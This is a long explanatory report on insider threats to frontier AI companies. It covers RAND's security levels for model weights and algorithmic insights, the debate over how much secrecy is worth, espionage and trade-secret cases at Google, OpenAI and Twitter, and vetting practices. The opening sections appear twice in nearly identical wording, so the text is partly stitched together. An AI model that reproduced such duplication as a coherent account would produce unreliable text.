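# Insider security for frontier AI research: vetting staff, monitoring communications and the limits of surveillance

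## What AI companies need to keep secret, and from whom

Insider security protects an organisation against people who already have authorised access to it. An insider may be an employee, a contractor or an executive, and may do harm deliberately, under pressure or through carelessness. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable AI models, have a particular reason to worry about insiders because much of what a competitor or a foreign intelligence service would want from them is knowledge in researchers' heads.

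Proposals for insider security draw on the practices of defence contractors and intelligence agencies. They include background checks, limits on who may know what, software that monitors files and messages and, at the extreme, guarded sites where staff would also live. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, complained in Situational Awareness (2024) that the leading labs measured their security against "random tech startups" rather than "key national defense projects". Two reports from RAND, an American research organisation, deal with two different secrets and work out in more detail what stronger protection would involve.

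### Weights and insights

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that make it work. Anyone who copies the file containing them can run the model without the company's restrictions or monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which drew on interviews with 32 experts, treats this file as the most valuable thing to guard and also one of the more manageable. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, while running a model of that kind cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words), so a thief would avoid nearly all of the expense. But the weights of a leading model run to terabytes, which makes an illicit copy easier to notice or block. Few of the many people who use the weights need to read them in full, so a company can keep them on servers behind an interface that lets staff run the model without downloading it.

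Many engineers need to know the model's architecture, meaning the layout of the network before training, and it is small enough to leave the company, as RAND put it, "in the mind of an engineer".

Architecture is one example of what security researchers now call algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make models better, or cheaper to train and run. These insights are found in code, documents, chat messages, whiteboards and people's memories. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, RAND, 20 July 2026) counts innovations in training, methods for improving a model after its main training, and tricks for running it faster or getting better answers out of it. An insight can be as large as a training system of tens of thousands of lines of code or short enough to explain in a few sentences.

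An insight's value has little to do with its size. Attention, the central mechanism of the transformer (the network design behind most current language models), is one of the most important ideas in the field. Workshop participants told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that an idea like it could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets*. The figure is his own, and he was asking for government help at the time. People can also steal information just by looking around. In experiments at 46 companies in eight countries in 2016, which RAND's researchers cite, hired testers captured sensitive information this way in 91 per cent of attempts, and about half of the attempts took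 less than 15 minutes.

Stolen weights also give a thief something different from a stolen algorithmic insight. The weights are a working model that the thief can use immediately but that becomes outdated, while an insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Between 2012 and 2023, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei put the yearly fall in cost at roughly fourfold. But an insight is of little direct use to a thief without the chips, data and engineers to apply it, though the thief could still sell it to someone who has them.

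### RAND's levels

RAND's researchers describe five classes of adversary and match each with a level of protection. The security levels (SL) for weights date from 2024, and the insight security levels (ISL) from 2026. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Adversary it is meant to stop | Rough scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
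| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with real access |
| 4 | Routine operations of leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations of the strongest states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

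A system at levels 1 to 4 "can likely thwart" its adversary, or most of that adversary's operations, while a system at level 5 is described only as plausibly able to do so. Insiders are in class 3 because a disgruntled senior researcher, who has little money but a lot of access, takes about as much effort to defend against as a criminal gang. Someone whom a foreign state has planted or recruited has that state's resources and falls under levels 4 and 5.

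To work out what each level needs, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed 44 attack vectors, or routes by which an insight could leak. These fall into nine categories, including malicious code, stolen passwords, break-ins and compromised suppliers. The researchers took 38 of the vectors from the work on weights and added six. Five of those six involve people talking or being watched: former employees, conversations designed to draw out information, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance inside it, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

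Twenty specialists then judged the attack routes, ten in person at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten in writing, and the team interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. The specialists marked each attack as feasible or not for each class of adversary, and the researchers converted the pooled answers into a score from 1 to 5. The specialists consistently named human intelligence as the highest-priority threat. This means spying by recruiting, bribing, seducing, coercing or planting people. They also thought even amateurs could exploit former employees or trick current ones.

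I would not rely too heavily on the scores. They record what a panel of twenty people thought possible and don't measure how often such attacks happen. The panel included three specialists in attacks through people and only one AI researcher.

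## What AI companies need to keep secret, and from whom

Insider security protects an organisation against people who already have authorised access to it. An insider may be an employee, a contractor or an executive, and may do harm on purpose, under pressure or through carelessness. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable AI models of their time, have a particular reason to worry about insiders because much of what a competitor or a foreign intelligence service would want from them is knowledge in researchers' heads.

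Proposals for insider security at AI companies draw on the practices of defence contractors and intelligence agencies. They include background checks, limits on who may know what, software that monitors files and messages and, at the extreme, guarded sites where staff would also live. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, complained in Situational Awareness (2024) that the leading labs measured their security against "random tech startups" when the right comparison was "key national defense projects". Two reports from RAND, an American research organisation, describe stronger protection in more detail, one for each of the companies' two main kinds of secret.

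### Weights and insights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies the file that holds them can run the model without the company's restrictions or monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which drew on interviews with 32 experts, treats this file as the most valuable thing to protect and one of the easier ones. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, while running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words), so a thief would avoid nearly all of the expense. But the weights of a leading model run to terabytes, which makes an illicit copy easier to notice or block. Many people use the weights but few need to read them in full, so a company can keep them on servers behind an interface that lets staff run the model without downloading it.

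The model's architecture, meaning the layout of the network before training, is harder to keep secret. Many engineers need to know it, and it is small enough to leave the company "in the mind of an engineer", as RAND put it.

Architecture is one example of what security researchers now call algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make models better, or cheaper to train and run. These insights exist in code, documents, chat messages, whiteboards and people's memories. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, RAND, 20 July 2026) includes in the term innovations in training, methods for improving a model after its main training, and tricks for running it faster or getting better answers out of it. An insight can be as large as a training system of tens of thousands of lines of code or short enough to explain in a few sentences.

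A research insight can be valuable however small it is. Attention, the mechanism at the heart of the transformer (the network design behind most current language models), is one of the most important ideas in the field, and workshop participants told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that an idea like it could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets* reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, spoke in March 2025 of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". The figure is his own, and he was asking for government help at the time. Information can also be stolen just by looking. In 2016 experiments at 46 companies in eight countries, which RAND's researchers cite, friendly hackers captured sensitive information this way in 91 per cent of attempts, and about half of the attempts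 took less than 15 minutes.

Weights and algorithmic insights also differ in what a thief gains from them. Stolen weights provide a working model immediately, but only one, and it becomes outdated. An insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold gain each year. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei put the yearly fall in cost at roughly fourfold. But an insight is of little use to a thief without the chips, data and engineers to apply it, though the thief could still sell it to someone who has them.

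### RAND's levels

RAND's researchers describe five classes of adversary and match each with a level of protection. The security levels (SL) for weights date from 2024, and the insight security levels (ISL) from 2026. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Adversary it should stop | Rough scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
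| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with real access |
| 4 | Routine operations of leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations of the strongest states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

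A system at security levels 1 to 4 "can likely thwart" the corresponding class of adversary, or most of its operations, whereas the claim for level 5 is only that a system could plausibly do so. Insiders are in class 3 because defending against a disgruntled senior researcher, who has little money but a great deal of access, takes about as much effort as defending against a criminal gang. An insider whom a foreign state has planted or recruited has that state's resources and so falls under levels 4 and 5.

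To work out what each level needs, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed 44 attack vectors, or routes by which an insight could escape, in nine categories, including malicious code, stolen passwords, break-ins and compromised suppliers. They took 38 from the work on weights and added six. Five of the new ones exploit what people say or display: former employees, conversations meant to draw out information, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance inside it, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

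Twenty specialists judged the attack routes in and around a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, ten in person and ten in writing, and the team interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. The specialists marked each attack as feasible or not for each class of adversary, and the researchers converted the pooled answers into scores from 1 to 5. Participants consistently named the highest-priority threat as human intelligence, which means spying by recruiting, bribing, seducing, coercing or planting people. They also thought that even amateurs could exploit former employees or trick current ones. The scores reflect what a small panel thought possible and are weak evidence of how often such attacks happen. Three of the twenty specialised in attacks through people, and only one was an AI researcher.

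The panel agreed that dividing up knowledge is the foundation for protecting insights and that staff are a primary risk. It also agreed on most of what levels 1 and 2 should contain, but split over more expensive measures. Some specialists from conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofed rooms and shielded buildings were necessary or worth the money, while those from the intelligence world mostly thought them essential against states. The two groups also disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets justified measures that slow research and strain its culture, though neither generally denied the need for strong security or its drawbacks.

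RAND's researchers set out what a company would need to protect a given insight against a given adversary, and leave the company to decide which insights deserve that protection.

### Kinds of insider

The word "insider" covers people with little in common, and a measure that works on one may do nothing about another.

A planted insider is already working for someone else when they join. RAND's researchers describe adversaries who train agents in advance to be strong candidates for sensitive jobs, which is expensive but very effective. Vetting means checking a person's identity, history, finances and ties before granting access, and again afterwards. It is most likely to catch planted insiders, because their outside ties already exist when they apply. Government vetting ends in a security clearance, a formal decision that a person may see classified information.

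An employee whom a spy service recruits with money or an appeal to belief may have been honest when hired. Continuous vetting, the automated and ongoing checking of records on people who already have access, might pick up sudden debts or an arrest. Behaviour analytics, software that learns each user's normal pattern and flags departures from it, might pick up odd downloads. Coerced insiders can show the same signs, but many would rather not cooperate. Blackmailers often talk someone into a small breach and then threaten to expose it. An employee in that position has some reason to confess early if the company makes confession safe, but very little if it punishes every breach.

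Staff who leave for a rival can take secrets with them even if no spy has recruited them. Data loss prevention software, which watches or blocks the movement of sensitive files out of an organisation, can stop them from copying documents in their last week. It cannot stop them from sharing what they remember, and some do not realise that what they remember is a company secret.

Vetting for disloyalty doesn't catch careless insiders, because they aren't disloyal. They talk too freely at a conference, in a field that values open discussion, to someone who has planned the conversation to draw information out of them. Training helps, and so does compartmentalization, which means giving each person only the information their job requires (the need-to-know rule). People cannot give away what they never knew. This applies to every kind of insider, though compartmentalization by itself only limits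 the damage.

Some people leak because they think the public or a regulator ought to know. Vetting is unlikely to flag them, and they may not consider themselves disloyal. A canary trap gives each recipient a slightly different version of a document, so that a leaked copy identifies its source. This can find leakers afterwards, but it finds whistleblowers who have exposed a real danger just as easily.

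Other measures restrict access by nationality or location. US export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is not a citizen, permanent resident, or protected refugee or asylee. A sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF) is a room or building that meets government standards for handling the most closely held intelligence. Any search for spies among staff must also account for the base rate, which is how common spies are in the population searched. If spies are rare, false positives (innocent people or harmless acts flagged as threats) can far outnumber the real cases.

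### How much secrecy buys

These secrets are worth guarding only if they stay valuable for long enough, and there is a respectable case that they do not. Researchers publish, change jobs, gossip and reach the same results independently. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a 2026 post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck writes that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which guide how to divide a computing budget between model size and training data, before DeepMind published them. Buck guessed that inside access is worth about as much as seeing two and a half months into the future, and found that company staff tended to give similar answers.

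Buck's guess covers only information that helps make AI safe, and he set aside as unimportant the training details that a competitor might want most. The guess also starts from the position of a well-connected outsider, to whom researchers at the companies occasionally let slip what seemed like important proprietary information. So the figure is small partly because such information already leaks.

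Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, offer harder evidence. If secrecy protected a lead well, these models ought to trail far behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that since January 2026 the best open models have lagged the best closed ones by four months on average. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and advocates open models, put the gap at 4.4 months in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The engineer Sebastian Raschka calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best open model had a score that a closed one had reached 93 days earlier, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison on 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, so some of the apparent catching-up may come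 from familiarity with the public tests.

These figures compare released models, but much of a secret's value can come before release. The clearest example is OpenAI's o1, the first of the "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek released its rival, R1, just four months after OpenAI announced o1. But Buck points out that OpenAI had already kept o1 secret for ten months, which makes the lead about fourteen months if counted from the start of that period.

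Labs can also catch up without rediscovering the ideas. Mint's *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reported complaints in July 2026 that Chinese labs were training their systems on the outputs of American models, which is called distillation. Buck thinks distillation is common enough that the gap between models understates the gap in algorithms. Vetting and monitoring staff cannot prevent it, because it is done through the company's own product.

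The best reply to the sceptics is that a lead of a few months can be very valuable. Closed models keep becoming able to do more valuable tasks, which leaves open ones in what Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, calls "perpetual catch-up". *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* adds that a developer with a large lead can use some of it to be more cautious, and that spies shrink the lead. If AI systems come to speed up AI research, a two-month lead may also represent far more progress than it does now. For this reason, Buck expects the insiders' advantage to shrink in the near term and then perhaps grow sharply. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, concluded that export controls and similar tools can delay the spread of AI but may not contain it permanently, and the same seems true of secrecy inside a company.

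The value of secrecy also depends on whom it would delay. OpenAI described GPT-3 in a public paper in May 2020. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* gives 85 per cent confidence that, over the next two years, the only developers of publicly known GPT-3-like models were machine-learning companies with more than $10 million in capital, some of them working with universities or state bodies. Stolen insights, like published ones, are mostly useful to well-funded organisations, which are also the hardest adversaries to keep out. According to RAND, the advantage from an insight may last weeks or years. The facilities that level 5 requires can take years to build and accredit, so a company that starts on one now would be building it largely for secrets that nobody has discovered yet.

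## How insiders have taken secrets from AI and technology companies

The best-documented theft of AI secrets by an insider took place at Google in 2022 and 2023. According to the published evidence, the engineer responsible, Linwei Ding, had worked there for about three years before he copied anything.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding came to the United States from China in 2010 for a master's degree, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. He worked for several Silicon Valley companies, joined Google in 2019 and became a permanent resident in 2021. At Google he developed software for the data centres where the company trains large AI models, and the job gave him authorised access to confidential material about the hardware and software.

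NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding* reports that prosecutors dated Ding's first upload to a personal Google Cloud account to 21 May 2022 and his last to 2 May 2023. By about June 2022 he was in talks to become chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese company. By early 2023 he was setting up his own company in China, Zhisuan, as its chief executive. According to prosecutors, he told Google about neither the talks nor his company. The copying and the job talks began within weeks of each other, so his disloyalty seems to have started with a career opportunity.

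The indictment of March 2024 alleged that Ding took more than 500 files, the expanded indictment of February 2025 alleged more than 1,000, and prosecutors at the trial presented evidence about more than 2,000 pages. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the jury found that the trade secrets covered Google's custom AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a networking card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. This material is closer to the know-how needed to use stolen model weights or algorithmic insights. It includes no weights and little that would count as an algorithmic insight in RAND's sense. In November 2023, Ding circulated a Zhisuan document with a promise to investors that "we just need to replicate and upgrade" Google's platform and then adapt it to Chinese conditions.

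Ding disguised the files as he copied them and, according to prosecutors, had someone else use his badge so that he appeared to be at work. But The Wire China (2026) reported that in November 2023 he openly pitched his company on stage in Beijing, at the demo day of MiraclePlus, a Chinese investment firm.

ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* describes what happened the following month, based on the first indictment. An alert about some uploads led an internal investigator at Google to question him, and he replied that he wanted evidence of his work and had no intention of leaving. He then booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned by email, less than two weeks after downloading the stolen files to his own computer. Google learned of the investor pitch soon afterwards, and the FBI searched his house and his cloud account.

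That was about a year and a half after the first upload. Data loss prevention software that blocked transfers to personal accounts might have stopped him at the first file. Google could evidently detect uploads by December 2023, but most of the material had left its control months earlier. A background check in 2019 would probably have found nothing, since the Chinese ventures did not yet exist. Asking again in 2022 might have helped a little, though he would have had a strong reason to lie. Stricter need-to-know rules could have reduced what he could reach, but only if Google had been willing to keep a software engineer away from details of the hardware his software ran on.

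At the Google engineer's trial in January 2026, the defence argued that the documents were not legally trade secrets, and that Google and the prosecutors were treating breaches of company rules as crimes. "You can be a bad employee," his lawyer told the jury, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). "That is not a crime." The jury convicted him on all 14 counts, seven of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

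Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that on 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts because the evidence could not show that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The relevant period was May 2022 to April 2023, when he was copying the files. He did not apply to a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai, which prosecutors had used to tie him to the state, until late 2023. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

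The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing. The State Department has since sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). Someone considering a similar theft could reasonably conclude that the criminal penalty is small compared with what the secrets might be worth.

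### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a former OpenAI engineer, on 9 October 2026 on one count of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, and the case has not yet gone to trial. Nobody has established that a foreign government was involved.

Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, studied at MIT and Berkeley, worked at Meta for five years and became a permanent resident of the United States in 2020. OpenAI hired him in July 2025. His ties to Saudi Arabia were public. The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* reported that a venture capital firm in Riyadh listed him as a partner and that he had talked on a podcast about building up expertise in America before eventually going home. Many immigrants in Silicon Valley have similar ties to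 their home countries.

Around mid-August 2026, about a year after Alfozan joined OpenAI, he asked one of the company's internal AI tools which meeting rooms could hold six or more people and where the company met outside partners, according to the complaint. A chatbot account linked to his wife, whom the complaint does not charge, contained requests for help building a hidden recorder. On 30 September, OpenAI staff found a small device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room where leaders held internal meetings and briefed government officials. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), Alfozan had no authority to enter the room or join its meetings.

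OpenAI says it identified the employee accused of bugging a company conference room by using its models "to understand the device and where it had come from", a spokesperson told AP (*FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room*, 2026). The evidence in the FBI's affidavit includes camera footage and a bag he left behind, according to *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026). Cameras elsewhere in the offices placed him near the room on ten days in September. The room had no camera until OpenAI installed one after finding the device, and on 5 October it recorded him looking behind the television. The same day he left a bag in a printer room, where security staff found that it contained his wallet, his ID and a second, similar circuit board. OpenAI has not explained what its models added to the evidence from cameras and logs, and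 it has an obvious interest in advertising them.

OpenAI could not read the files on the recorder's memory card, and said when Alfozan was arrested that it had no sign he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. But by late November prosecutors had told the court that one of his devices held 540 recordings, including dozens of OpenAI meetings. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which relayed a Financial Times report, put the total at more than 160 hours. The recordings included at least one meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government. Prosecutors also accuse him of photographing a confidential document setting out the terms of a deal with another company.

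They say he made the recordings over three weeks in September, but the original complaint dated the device's installation to about 28 September. If both statements are right, something was recording before anyone installed the device that staff found. Either way, the alleged bugging would have run for weeks before a check, which Antena 3 described as routine, ended it.

It is still unclear whether a foreign government was involved. In the week before a bail hearing on 24 November, prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that Alfozan was a spy, a thief of trade secrets or an agent of another country. Days later they filed documents about his contacts in August and September with Saudi Arabia's communications ministry, including the minister, and about his searches for internal information on OpenAI's dealings with Saudi officials. AFP's *US judge orders engineer held without bail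 in OpenAI recording device case* (2026) reported that prosecutors had also told the court in October that his wife and baby left the country the day after his arrest, on tickets that a Saudi military official had paid for. His lawyers say he was an over-curious tinkerer with no worse intentions. They say he had booked his own one-way flight to Saudi Arabia in advance, and that he had a US naturalisation interview on 6 November.

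Judge Alex Tse, who had refused Alfozan bail in October, released him on a $1 million bond. According to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*, Tse told the hearing that the case before him was not, for now, about spying. A prosecutor said at the same hearing that investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer, as Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* also reported. The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

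If the allegations are true, compartmentalization kept Alfozan out of the meetings, but he got round it with a recorder that sells for $24. A locked door and a camera would have been the obvious protection for the room. OpenAI could also have stopped its internal assistant from telling any engineer who asked where sensitive meetings took place. A sweep found the device, and more frequent sweeps would have shortened the time it could record. Vetting seems unlikely to have helped, because even investigators with access to his accounts and devices have not established that he was working for anyone, and a recruiter would have had far less information.

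### Ahmad Abouammo at Twitter

A foreign state's role is much clearer in the case of Ahmad Abouammo, whom a US jury convicted in 2022 of spying for Saudi Arabia while he worked at Twitter. Prosecutors showed that he took hundreds of thousands of dollars to pass on private information about users linked to criticism of the kingdom. The court sentenced him to 42 months in prison. Prosecutors accused a second Twitter employee, Ali Alzabarah, of giving Saudi officials similar help, but he left the United States before they could charge him. Prosecutors cited his departure when they argued that Alfozan should stay in jail.

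Saudi officials wanted to know who their anonymous critics were, and an employee could find out. AI companies also hold large amounts of private material from their users, so an insider there could be worth bribing even if he knew nothing about how the models work. Protecting this material takes different measures from protecting model weights. Few employees need to look up an individual customer's details, so a company can require a reason for each search and have somebody review the log. Checks on an employee's finances might also catch payments on this scale, if the money passes through accounts that the checks cover.

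At least one other case involves a foreign country. The Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* announced that a grand jury had indicted three engineers for conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other companies. They are accused of transferring confidential data to unauthorised places, including Iran. An indictment is only an accusation, but if people did conspire in this way, they would be harder to stop than one person acting alone, because colleagues who might otherwise notice something odd would be part of the plot.

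### Employees who change jobs

Most staff who take secrets probably go to a nearby competitor, and the companies usually resolve the dispute in civil court. xAI sued a former engineer who left for OpenAI, claiming that he took confidential files with him. The largest current dispute, between OpenAI and Apple, is over plans for consumer devices rather than AI models.

In a July 2026 lawsuit, Apple accused one former employee of downloading dozens of files about unreleased products before he left for OpenAI, and another of passing on information about suppliers, according to The Insider's *OpenAI подала в суд на Apple, обвинив её в краже коммерческой тайны*. OpenAI rejected the accusations in August and called the suit an attempt to stop it from hiring Apple's employees. A court order already requires OpenAI to stop using Apple's confidential information.

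In November OpenAI countersued, accusing Apple of similar conduct. It alleges that an employee worked at OpenAI for six months, sent dozens of documents to his personal phone numbers, then returned to Apple and presented OpenAI's plans to senior staff at Apple's request. 24 Chasa's *OpenAI завежда контраиск срещу Apple за кражба на търговска тайна* also reported OpenAI's claim that Apple encourages staff to mix work files with personal iCloud accounts so that it can accuse them of theft when they leave. Apple calls the counterclaims an attempt to distract from its own case, and neither side has proved its claims.

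The allegations on both sides concern documents that left through personal accounts, email or phones, much as Ding's did. A company that strictly separates work from personal devices would prevent much of this, and would also protect honest employees from disputes years later over old files on a home laptop. But it could not claim a departing engineer's experience unless it could show that some particular part of it was a secret.

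### Training and the hiring of former intelligence officers

OpenAI was warning its staff about spies before it found the recorder. In one training scenario, described in a Wall Street Journal article in Mint, a stranger with a child befriends an employee who has also brought a child to a San Francisco playground. The stranger comes back regularly and asks about work during small talk. Other sessions cover offers of money, eavesdropping in cafés and "honey pots", agents who use sex or romance to get close to a target. Trainers tell of a foreign service that sent a blonde woman with Champagne to an American diplomat in Russia. When he turned her away, it sent a redhead and then a young man.

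The more mundane advice is that employees should not wear the company logo outside the office, should use laptop privacy screens on public transport, and should wipe whiteboards in case kitchen or cleaning staff are compromised. Anthropic and Google have given their staff similar warnings about approaches from outsiders. These habits take little effort and deal with several of the routes that worried RAND's panel, especially conversations designed to draw out information and people reading screens over a shoulder.

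Security training is meant for loyal employees who might be fooled. Ding did not need a stranger to trick him into sharing secrets, and Abouammo took money for what he passed on. Training might still have helped indirectly if it made colleagues quicker to report something strange, such as a request to use somebody else's badge. Nobody has published evidence on how often training has this effect.

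AI companies have also been hiring people who used to do this work for governments. Revelio Labs, which tracks recruitment, told Reuters that counterintelligence jobs are new at frontier AI companies and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have advertised more of them in the last couple of years. Most pay between $200,000 and about $500,000, according to *Help wanted*, the Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, on its board in 2024. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, who used to run cybersecurity at the NSA. Directors and advisers don't investigate employees, so the job advertisements are better evidence that daily practice has changed. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, has gone further by setting up an "Intelligence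 Fusion Centre", and is looking for an intelligence officer in Taiwan with at least ten years of counterintelligence experience.

Former intelligence officers know how recruiters choose and approach a target, which few corporate security staff have had reason to learn. Security teams have less power over senior people, and Kathy Lavinder, who recruits security chiefs, pointed out that they have no veto over what an executive does in private. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia on 12 November after reports of two extramarital affairs, one of them with an alleged Chinese spy. Reuters did not report that any secrets had been passed on. Aernout Reijmer, ASML's former security chief, told Reuters that about 90 per cent of the companies he knows ignore the risk of a spy getting close to an executive because it sounds like James Bond.

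### The insiders nobody has caught

After Alfozan's arrest, Randy Watt, whose firm sells security assessments to companies, told the Journal that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there." He offered no data for the ratio, which would be hard to measure. The people in this section are known because something went wrong for them, and their mistakes were often large. Ding uploaded files to an account in his own name and then advertised his experience with Google's systems from a stage. A patient spy with professional support would avoid both mistakes. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who gave atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union during the Second World War, did not confess until 1950.

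Thefts that leave evidence behind are also more likely to reach court. Ding's prosecutors had files and upload records, and Alfozan's have a recorder and audio. None of these cases is based on someone remembering a training method and describing it to a new employer or a foreign official, although RAND's researchers worry most about this kind of leak when they write about insights. A company that planned its defences from court cases alone would spend heavily on monitoring files and very little on what its staff say.

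None of these people appears to have been a planted agent. Ding's disloyalty began about three years into the job, and the earliest act alleged in the complaint against Alfozan came about 13 months after he joined. These cases give reason to doubt that checks at hiring would do much unless companies repeat them. They are weak evidence of how common planted agents are, because the public record would look the same whether such agents are rare in AI companies or just harder to catch.

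## Vetting people before and during employment

Employers vet people to predict whether they will abuse the access that comes with a job, based on their history and current circumstances. A private company relies on public and commercial records and on whatever the candidate discloses. The US government can also use police and intelligence files, interview neighbours, and threaten applicants with prison for lying. Most proposals for AI companies fall between the two, with heavier checks on the people who could do the most damage.

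### What a private employer can check

A careful employer first verifies a new hire's identity. US employers must inspect documents showing a new employee's identity and permission to work in the country, but someone using a stolen identity can pass this inspection. KnowBe4, which sells security training, disclosed in 2024 that it had hired a North Korean posing as an American software engineer. The impostor had passed four video interviews and a background check, which found nothing because the identity belonged to a real American with a clean record. KnowBe4 noticed only when the laptop it had sent out began loading malware.

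Screening firms then check the candidate's claims. They contact universities and former employers, who often confirm little beyond dates and job titles, and search court records where the candidate has lived. These checks work much better for someone who grew up in Ohio than for someone who moved to the United States at 28. The employer also checks the candidate's name against government sanctions lists, but these include only people a government has already identified, and a competent intelligence service would not send one of them.

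Open-source research is probably a private company's best way to learn something useful about a candidate. An analyst searches papers, patents, company registers and social media for ties the candidate has not mentioned. US arms-export rules offer a workable definition of the ties that matter. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that those rules let some employers screen staff for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, including regular travel there, continuing contact with the country's agents or nationals, and business or financial ties.

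Research like this would have shown that a Riyadh venture firm publicly listed Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI, as a partner. It is less obvious what OpenAI should have done about it, since such ties are common in Silicon Valley. The sensible next step is to interview the candidate and look harder if they conceal the tie, though an open explanation is some reassurance. California's law on background reports can discourage this kind of research, because candidates may ask to see what an outside investigator wrote.

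### How a top-secret clearance works

People cannot apply for a US security clearance themselves. A government agency or contractor has to sponsor them for a job that requires access to classified information, and with narrow exceptions they must be US citizens. An AI company therefore cannot have its researchers cleared unless they also do classified work, even if its own secrets are very valuable.

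The applicant begins with Standard Form 86 (SF-86), a questionnaire that runs to more than a hundred pages. It asks for ten years of addresses and jobs, and for details of relatives, foreign contacts and travel, debts, drug use, arrests and some mental health history. Knowingly lying on it is a federal crime that carries up to five years in prison. Investigators can check each answer, so even a dishonest applicant gives them useful information.

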